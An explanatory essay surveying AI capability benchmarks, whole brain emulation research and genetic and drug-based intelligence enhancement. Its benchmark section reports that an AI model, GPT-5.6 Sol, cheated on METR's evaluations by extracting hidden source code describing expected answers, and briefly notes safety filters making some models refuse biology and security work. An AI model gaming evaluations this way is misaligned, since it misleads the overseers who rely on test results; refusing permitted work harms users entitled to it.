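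On METR's scale, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in 2025. By spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above that. Measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them, and METR had too few.

Cheating also made one model's horizon hard to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR gave no robust figure for Sol's horizon because the result depended so heavily on how such attempts were counted. In METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, the capability tests included only five tasks, all difficult.

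In November, METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so these horizons are less certain than the early ones.

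A 50 per cent success rate would also be too low for most jobs. In METR's early results, the horizon for 80 per cent success was only about a fifth as long as the one for 50 per cent, which makes β about 0.86 on the curve above. A model with the same β and a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 8-hour tasks, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. The 12-minute figure is probably too low, because a few faulty tasks in the set are enough to keep any model below 99 per cent. Still, a system that sometimes completes a week's work can be unreliable on tasks that take an hour.

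### Where current systems fail

The November update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

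Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, as in METR's results, the agents could carry out research but had trouble producing research that an expert would accept.

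Agents also struggle when they have to find the relevant facts for themselves. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test with long assignments in eleven fields and a default limit of eight hours per assignment. One assignment, described in Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, requires the agent to search about 2,000 files while working on the purchase of a snack company. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12 per cent, and every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters, which make some models refuse work in biology and computer security, lowered a few scores, but they don't explain the zeros in law. It would help to know how many of these assignments a human specialist could finish in eight hours.

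Claude scored 100 per cent in Mercor's accounting study, where the task was well defined, but nearly every model scored zero in finance when it had to work out what mattered in many documents. Most office work lies somewhere between these two kinds of task.

Models also state falsehoods with confidence. One test of factual knowledge, scored from −100 to +100, penalises wrong answers. The best score in November was 54, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026).

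Some weaknesses appear only when several AI systems have to cooperate. In a computer game where a virtual rope ties the players together, human teams won 84 per cent of the time and teams of different AI models won 14 per cent, according to Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026). The human figure comes from only 25 games, and Skillprint sells tests of this kind. However, the AI teams also did worse as they grew from two members to four, which is evidence against the assumption that more copies always help.

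AI agents look less capable in records of real work inside AI companies than in METR's chart. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March (OpenAI). They did best at communication tasks, completing 69 per cent, but work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In September, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

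The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the exaggeration is growing. OpenAI's figures do imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. The agents succeeded on slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the task length at which they succeed half the time is roughly two hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's new tasks.

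Part of this difference comes from how each group measures human time. METR's testers were usually new to the project they worked on, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take a newcomer a day or more, and an agent is usually a newcomer too. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's figure as the length of job an office can hand over to an agent. But in his data, the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks also nearly tripled in seven months.

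### How sceptics and believers read the record

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would later date AGI's arrival to "about this time", and perhaps to this model (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, disputed this within days (Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, 2026). Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks learn statistical patterns and become unreliable in situations unlike their training. He thinks dependable AI will have to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

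Both sides can cite Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence. The model described the games in a compact notation much like algebra, and when it had access to a computer, it wrote programs to search for solutions. Marcus can point out that it succeeded by using symbols and rules, as he always said a machine would have to. His opponents can reply that a neural network came up with the notation when the task required it, without anyone building it in.

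Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, because text leaves most of this out. He has also argued that a system which writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of being a fatal error, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

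(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time.

LeCun's calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Astra worked for about 15 hours on each of the two Erdős problems it solved in the fixed-budget run, and a computer checked every line of the final proofs. The model must have made many mistakes and recovered from them. The formula may still describe work that gives no sign when something has gone wrong. His point about the physical world is harder to test with exams taken at a computer. In any case, he objects to one method of building intelligent machines, and expects machines built by other methods to surpass people eventually.

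François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a high score proves little if the system had unlimited practice. In a 2024 podcast interview, he called language models a dead end for AGI and said OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Astra's result counts against that judgment by his own standard. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, but people lost that advantage within six months. The foundation's article on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a "step-function change" but still not AGI, because the real world is more open-ended than the games.

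People who expect superintelligence soon put more weight on the speed of change than on any single score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones. He sees no clear bottleneck and thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The record supports him on speed. Tier 4 went from 5 to 97.6 per cent in fourteen months, and in early 2025 the best models still scored below the average accountant in Mercor's study. But these are mostly tests with clear answers, and extrapolating from them assumes that the same methods will work for the remaining tasks.

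### From many tasks to nearly all

The tasks on which machines have beaten people are not a fair sample of all intellectual tasks, so present results don't show that machines can beat people at every one. If there were a machine for each task that greatly exceeded the best people, one large computer could run them all, and together they would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

Training by trial and error needs answers that can be checked, and researchers who design tests also prefer them. Machines therefore get the most practice at the kinds of task that appear most often in tests, so their test results are weaker evidence of how well they do other tasks.

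The results are better evidence against claims that AI could never do something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the recent results "an existence proof" that AI can produce important mathematics that no human had produced. It was once reasonable to think that a model trained on human writing could never do this. One success is enough to refute such a claim, which can't be established by the failures of one year's models. However, deciding which theorems are worth proving is a different task from proving them, and Bloom chose the Erdős problems for Epoch AI's test.

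Some of the remaining gap may be fairly easy to close. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when the software around it preserved its reasoning, so better memory might also help an agent keep track of 2,000 files. Reliability is harder to improve. A machine that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. People make mistakes at least as often in many kinds of work, but they notice and fix many of them. A machine that did the same could be reliable over a long job without being perfect at any step, as Astra's checked proofs suggest.

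Judgment is probably the largest part of the gap. A scientist may not learn for ten years whether a research programme was a good idea, and nobody can train a model on millions of such programmes. But scientists acquire good judgment from the few dozen projects of a single career and from what they read and hear from colleagues. So it must be physically possible to learn good judgment from that little evidence, although no developer knows how to make a machine do it.

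Better-than-human judgment might also be hard to recognise. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match, professional commentators thought one of its moves was a mistake, and the rest of the game proved them wrong. METR's staff were probably right that the tests the models designed were useless. If a later model designs a better test than any they could think of, they may need to run it for months to find out.

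## Could a human brain be copied into a computer?

Developers don't know how to train a machine to have good judgment, but some people already have it. Whole brain emulation would copy such a person's brain into a computer, along with everything the person had learned. Chalmers's emulation argument assumes only that someone could do this eventually. Whether anyone can do it in practice depends on microscopes, chips and neuroscience, and on how much of the brain's detail the copy must include.

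### Emulation and simulation

A simulation only has to match a system's behavior, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal processes that cause it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. No amount of training on the diary would fix this, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of a brain.

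Emulation doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read if he copies every letter accurately. Similarly, someone emulating a brain has to know how neurons affect one another, but not how billions of them together produce a joke or a proof. But because the scribe can't read the book, he can't tell letters from smudges or use the meaning of a passage to notice a mistake. People who copy a brain without understanding it likewise don't know which details they can safely leave out.

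### Levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, lists possible levels of detail and estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time at each one. The last column compares these estimates with Colossus 2's peak of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s | Colossus 2 machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | less than a millionth |
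| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | about 1/1,500 |
| Electrical currents in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 7 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 7,000 |
| Amounts of each protein | 10^26 | 70,000 |
| States of groups of joined proteins | 10^27 | 700,000 |
| Positions of those groups within the cell | 10^30 | 700 million |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 7 × 10^21 |

Most participants at the workshop behind the roadmap expected the necessary level of detail to be between spikes and chemical concentrations. The computing power required varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 is lower because it is for doing the brain's tasks by any method, whereas an emulation has to use the brain's own method.

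Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still don't know which level is right, and they think only experiments can settle it. Researchers would have to build models of a small animal at several levels and see which ones behave like the animal. That requires recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and running a model built from both.

### Recording a living brain

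A map of the brain's wiring shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Recordings of brain activity supply some of that information, and researchers can also use them to check the finished model.

Researchers record neurons either with electrodes or by altering an animal's genes so that active neurons glow under a microscope. Electrodes can detect every spike but reach relatively few cells, while microscopes can follow many more cells but are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "whole brain" recording as one that captures more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, with each neuron distinguishable. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. The closest case is the zebrafish larva, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. Microscopes can capture roughly 80 per cent of them, about once a second. In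 the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, researchers have recorded about half. In mice the record is around a million neurons out of 70 million, mostly near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light.

Human brains are much harder to record. Surgeons have used fine probes during operations to record up to about 100 neurons at once for 10 to 20 minutes. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has historically doubled roughly every five years, and light-based methods have recently sped up that growth. At the older pace, going from 100 neurons to all 86 billion would take about 150 years. Zanichelli and colleagues suspect that recording them all at once will never happen, since no existing method both covers the whole human brain and resolves single neurons.

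Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how its neurons behave mainly from their structure. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning many such relationships in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to larger brains. Nobody knows how well relationships found in these animals would hold in humans.

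### Mapping the connectome

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain, so a person could be copied this way only after death.

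The first connectome, of *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, mainly because software now does most of the tracing. In the fruit fly, tracing one neuron took 11 hours of human work in 2018. Within a few years, correcting the software's tracing of a neuron took 19 minutes.

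Even at $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the price to about one cent per neuron.

The largest piece of human brain mapped so far at the necessary resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient with epilepsy. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is about 0.00007 to 0.00008 per cent of it. (Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007 per cent in one place and 0.000001 per cent in another, which is about 70 times too small.) The sample contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and imaging it produced 1,400 terabytes of data. When the researchers first released the data, they had fully corrected the digital reconstructions of only 104 neurons. Imaging a whole human brain this way within ten years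 would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

Newer methods may be much cheaper. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for human corrections. The essay argues that three advances have since reduced the total to about $100 million:

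- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size with a polymer, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections.
- Protein barcodes give each neuron its own colour, which makes it easier to follow.
- PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, checks the traced neurons with high accuracy.

If that estimate is right, a mouse connectome would cost about $1.40 per neuron, though nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so mapping one at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost around $240 billion.

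### Running a human-sized model

Computers can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. The model ran up to about 120 times slower than a real brain, and the researchers simulated about five minutes of its activity.

The result was the size of a human brain but not a copy of one. The Fudan team had no map of the connections between neurons in a human brain, so they estimated the wiring from medical scans of one researcher's head. Each point in the scans covered a cube three millimetres across, which holds roughly two million neurons, and the team had to guess how those neurons connected. They also used about 600 synapses per neuron, far fewer than a real brain has. After tuning, the model's activity matched real brain scans fairly well, but scans average over so many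 cells that very different networks could produce the same scan.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needs of two kinds of model, a simpler one that treats each neuron as a single point and another that divides each neuron into five compartments and models the electrical currents in each. For a mouse, they estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need as much as mouse neurons, 86 billion of them would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. El Capitan, an existing American supercomputer, has about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which is enough of both in theory.

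These figures could easily be too low. Some neuroscientists think a faithful model would need hundreds of compartments per neuron, which would increase the computation required roughly in proportion. Both models also leave out glia and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Moving data between chips could slow the machine down too.

But the main limit for now is data, so a faster computer wouldn't have made the Fudan model a copy of anyone. Even in small animals, researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain, and for humans they have almost no data on either.

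### The fruit fly

The best evidence about whether the method works comes from fruit flies, which can walk, fly, court, fight and learn with about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly's brain with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs, letting the total leak away over time, and firing if the total reaches a threshold. Shiu's team took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome, and used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to set whether it excites or inhibits the others.

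Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the strength of a single synapse, so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Then they compared the model with real flies, in which they could switch particular neurons on or off. The model got 91 per cent of 164 predictions right. For example, it correctly predicted that one little-understood class of taste neurons suppresses feeding. The predictions about grooming are a more independent test than those about feeding, because the researchers had used feeding to tune the model.

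This was an impressive result for such a crude model, but the model was far from a complete fly. Its neurons stayed silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active, and it had no body. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds shares, claimed to have embodied a fly's brain by connecting a model of it to a simulated body. The connectome Shiu used in 2024 covers only the brain, not the nerve cord, which is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and contains the neurons that move the legs. Making a body walk with that connectome requires other software to do the nerve cord's work, and it can be hard to tell how much of the walking comes from the brain model.

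In September 2026 researchers published a connectome of a male fly that includes the brain and the nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The map contains about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the nerve cord.

People soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing games such as Doom and Beat Saber, a rhythm game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those he could check did not simulate the full path from the senses through the connectome to movement. The Beat Saber video's creator acknowledged that the system had over-learned a single song and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the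 connectome, and that program could have learned the task without the connectome.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

An experiment published a few weeks earlier shows how misleading such training can be. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a simulated fly's body to the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's neurons received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically. Since *C. elegans* has no legs, the skill must have come from the training, and they conclude that the model teaches us nothing about either animal.

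This is a serious problem for one proposed test of emulations. In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues suggested an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour from a real animal's, whatever was happening inside it. The sphinx might pass if it were tested only on walking. Like the language model trained on a diary, it is a simulation, and we can't tell it from an emulation by how well it behaves in familiar situations.

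The sphinx also affects how to interpret *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which describes a controller based on the fly's own connectome. After training, the controller could move a simulated fly in several ways, even though it left out the number of synapses in each connection and the chemicals the neurons release. The paper presents this as evidence that the wiring is enough to control a body. Successful walking can't establish that, because a worm's wiring was enough too. Only performance beyond that of a scrambled connectome can be attributed to the fly's wiring.

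In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made that comparison without any training. They used a female fly's connectome of 172,433 neurons and kept every setting from Shiu's model. Fixed rules converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and activity in the leg neurons into steps. They released twenty virtual flies in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls.

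| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Scrambled wiring | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The scrambled version kept each neuron's number of connections, and whether they excited or inhibited, but changed which neurons they joined. The mushroom body is the part of a fly's brain that learns about smells. These comparisons are good evidence that the pattern of connections itself is useful, which the sphinx could not show. However, the researchers wrote the rule that produced the stepping movements, so the experiment tests how the brain steers but not how a fly walks.

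In the same model, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 nerve pathways whose function is known, and only seven did what they do in a living fly. The escape pathway failed because it relies partly on a direct electrical link between two cells, which the map did not include. When the researchers added the link by hand, the signal got through. A smell activated 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in real flies, until the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value. When they put the model in a body, extra activity on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

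A worm's connectome has similar gaps. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, for more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. This helps explain why nobody has completely emulated the worm, which has 300 neurons, forty years after its connectome was published.

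### The missing rules of learning

A connectome contains the results of everything the animal had learned, but it doesn't show how the synapses would change with new experience. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware needed for two models, but neither model includes lasting changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories. At best, an emulated scientist without such changes would be like a patient with severe amnesia, who can discuss a problem intelligently but has forgotten the discussion an hour later.

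Neuroscientists know some of the rules for how connections between neurons change. In many synapses, the connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one, and weaker if the sending neuron fires just after. But this simple rule gives wrong predictions when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts. Lasting changes also take hours or days and depend on long chains of chemical reactions, which are difficult to observe in living tissue. Brains also grow new connections and remove old ones.

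Once researchers know a rule, they can add it to a model. For example, dopamine weakens certain synapses in a fly's mushroom body when a smell comes with something unpleasant. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their virtual fly, and the fly began to avoid a smell it had previously approached. The learning became specific to one smell only after they made the correction to the odour synapses described above. This rule covers one part of a small brain, whereas a human emulation would need the rules for the cortex and probably different ones for other regions.

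### Speed, copies and running costs

An exact emulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as the original, but its owners could copy an emulation of an exceptional scientist thousands of times and run every copy faster than a living brain. They could also save an emulation after a good night's sleep and start every working day from that state, although each restart would erase whatever it had learned since.

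A useful emulation might not need to preserve the person exactly. People disagree about whether an emulation would need a copy of its original body, since hormones affect mood and many skills depend on the shape of the limbs. But people who lose a limb or receive a cochlear implant keep their memories and expertise. An emulation that could do excellent physics would be valuable even if its personality differed slightly from the original person's.

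Running an emulated brain would be expensive at today's prices, mostly because of memory. Holding 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would take about 16,000 to 32,000 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $420–850 million at $26,000 each. Spread over five years, that is $85–170 million a year. The chips would use 11 to 23 megawatts, adding $10–20 million a year for electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. One emulated scientist would cost $95–190 million a year, hundreds of times as much as a living one. If each synapse needed only one byte, the total would fall to about $7 million a year.

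The emulation's speed depends on how often the program updates its synapses. An H100 takes about 27 milliseconds to read through its whole memory, so a program that updated every synapse ten thousand times a second would run about 270 times slower than a living brain. If it updated synapses only when spikes arrived, about once a second on average, the same chips could in the best case run the emulation nearly 40 times faster than a living brain. The cost per year of thinking would then fall to between $2.5 million and $5 million. Real programs would fall short of this because fetching scattered data and sending spikes between chips takes time.

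The speed of light limits how fast an emulation could run. A spike takes about a millisecond to affect a neighbouring neuron. If the emulation ran a million times faster than the brain, the computer would have one nanosecond to deliver the signal, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. A computer that filled a building could not send signals from one end to the other that quickly. Engineers could place neighbouring neurons on the same chip, but a million-fold speed-up would still require much smaller and denser hardware than today's. A thousand-fold speed-up would be much less demanding, since light travels 300 metres in the time available.

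The arithmetic that AI chips can do per dollar has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If memory per dollar grew as quickly, the cost of an emulation would fall a thousandfold in about 17 years, but memory has been improving more slowly. After the first emulation, each extra copy would need only hardware and electricity, because nobody would have to scan the brain again.

### When could it happen?

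One of the few recent estimates of when a human brain could be emulated comes from an essay published by Asimov Press. Its author thought brain emulation was absurd in 2023, but has since spent a year studying the subject and now expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years and of a human brain "likely in the next few decades". The estimate is informed, but it is one person's judgment.

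The cost of mapping each neuron fell 165-fold between the first worm connectome and the recent work on zebrafish, halving about every five years. At that pace, getting from $100 to one cent per neuron would take another 13 halvings, or about 70 years. If the cheaper mouse project succeeds at $1.40 per neuron, only about seven halvings would remain, which would take less than 40 years. This rough estimate makes "a few decades" plausible for the connectome if the new methods work as well as their developers hope.

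There is no similar trend for learning rules, or for predicting how a neuron behaves from its structure. Solving these problems could take ten years or a hundred. Past progress may also be a poor guide because the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and they think a successful mouse emulation would probably attract enormous investment in a human one. A mouse brain is already too large for researchers to record all its activity, so emulating one would show that they could fill in the missing activity from structure alone, as they would have to for a human brain.

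## Can biology make people much smarter?

Because a living brain already works, enhancing it doesn't require mapping its synapses or discovering how it learns, which are the hardest parts of copying one. The mildest methods are drugs, training and better nutrition. Stronger methods would change the genes a person starts life with, and the evidence for them is mostly calculations.

### Drugs and training

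Researchers usually measure the effect of a drug or a training course in standard deviations. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 would equal 3 points if it applied to intelligence as a whole.

Stimulants have had small effects on healthy adults' mental test scores. Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in 2020 and found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 for modafinil, a narcolepsy drug. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. A 2015 analysis of stimulants by Irena Ilieva and colleagues found a gain of about 0.13 standard deviations in working memory, but about 0.45 in recalling material after a delay.

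A better score on a short memory test doesn't necessarily mean better thinking. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues asked 40 people to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. On methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine, they worked longer and tried more moves than on a placebo, but the items they chose were worth less. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs.

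Supplements look no more powerful. *SRG 4*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen would not be surprised if creatine gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. Julia Sandkühler and colleagues tested creatine's effect in 2023 by giving 123 people creatine and a placebo for six weeks each. The gains were roughly 1 to 2.5 IQ points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

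Mental training improves the skill that people practise. In the best-known exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a sequence and responds whenever an item matches the one *n* steps earlier. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined the trials and estimated that this training adds 3 or 4 IQ points. But in some trials the comparison group did nothing, so the trained group may have improved partly because it expected to. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues examined 145 comparisons and found no convincing gain in general reasoning when the comparison group was also given an activity.

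There is better evidence that ordinary schooling raises intelligence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of school raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. But nobody has shown that the gains keep accumulating for decades, and most people in rich countries already spend more than ten years at school.

Average IQ scores also rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Participants in the *SRG 4* discussion suggest better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead as causes, and one estimates that correcting iodine deficiency raises scores by 3 to 4 points on average. These measures mostly remove harm, so a child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. Such measures help people reach the normal human range but give little reason to expect anyone to exceed it.

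### Heritability and polygenic scores

Genetic methods depend on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.8 and fraternal twins' at 0.5. Sharing the other half of these genes seems to add 0.3 to the correlation, so all of them would account for 0.6, or 60 per cent of the variation.

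*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) assumes that IQ is 60 to 80 per cent heritable. Heritability describes the causes of existing differences between people, so a high figure doesn't mean that intelligence is fixed. Average IQ scores have risen (the Flynn effect) far too quickly for evolution to be responsible.

Heritability also doesn't identify which genes matter, so researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate the small difference in test scores associated with each common variant. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighted by those estimates. By 2018, studies of about 300,000 people had produced scores that predicted roughly 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence, compared with about 25 per cent for height.

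Some of that predictive power doesn't help in choosing between siblings, because it reflects the home parents provide rather than the effects of the child's own genes. For example, if parents who carry certain genetic variants also tend to own more books, those variants will correlate with higher test scores even if they do nothing in the child's brain. Siblings share a home, so this part of the prediction disappears when researchers compare them.

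The loss appears to be large for intelligence. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, genetic differences explain about 14 per cent of the variation in IQ in within-family estimates, and existing scores capture only 4.9 per cent. Researchers still dispute why twin studies give higher estimates. Rare variants, which most of the within-family studies miss, may account for some of the gap. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones.

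### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Five to seven days after fertilisation, a clinic can remove a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, which later forms the placenta, as *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes. A laboratory reads the DNA, and the parents can implant the embryo with the highest polygenic score first. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

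gain = *i* × *r* × 10.6.

Here *i* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. The 10.6 is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings. It is smaller than the general population's 15 because siblings inherit from the same two parents, which removes about half of the variance, and 15 divided by the square root of 2 is 10.6.

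With 10 embryos, *i* is 1.54. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.32, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points. If the score explains 10 per cent across the population but only 5 per cent between siblings, the gain falls to less than 4 points.

Choosing from more embryos helps only a little. Karavani and colleagues show that the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. The logarithm of 1,000 is three times that of 10, so choosing from 1,000 embryos brings only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from 10. Better genetic scores help more, but a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

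Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, made the best-known estimates of what selection could do:

| Selection | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | less than 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | less than 130 |

If the predictable part of the differences in IQ between siblings has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the lowest and highest of ten siblings would be about 23 points apart, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016).

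Karavani and colleagues reached a much lower figure five years later. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of 500 random pairs of people from a Greek study, then scored them with a predictor that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best of 10 embryos was about 3 points above the average embryo, and the best of 5, a typical number for one round of IVF, about 2.5 points.

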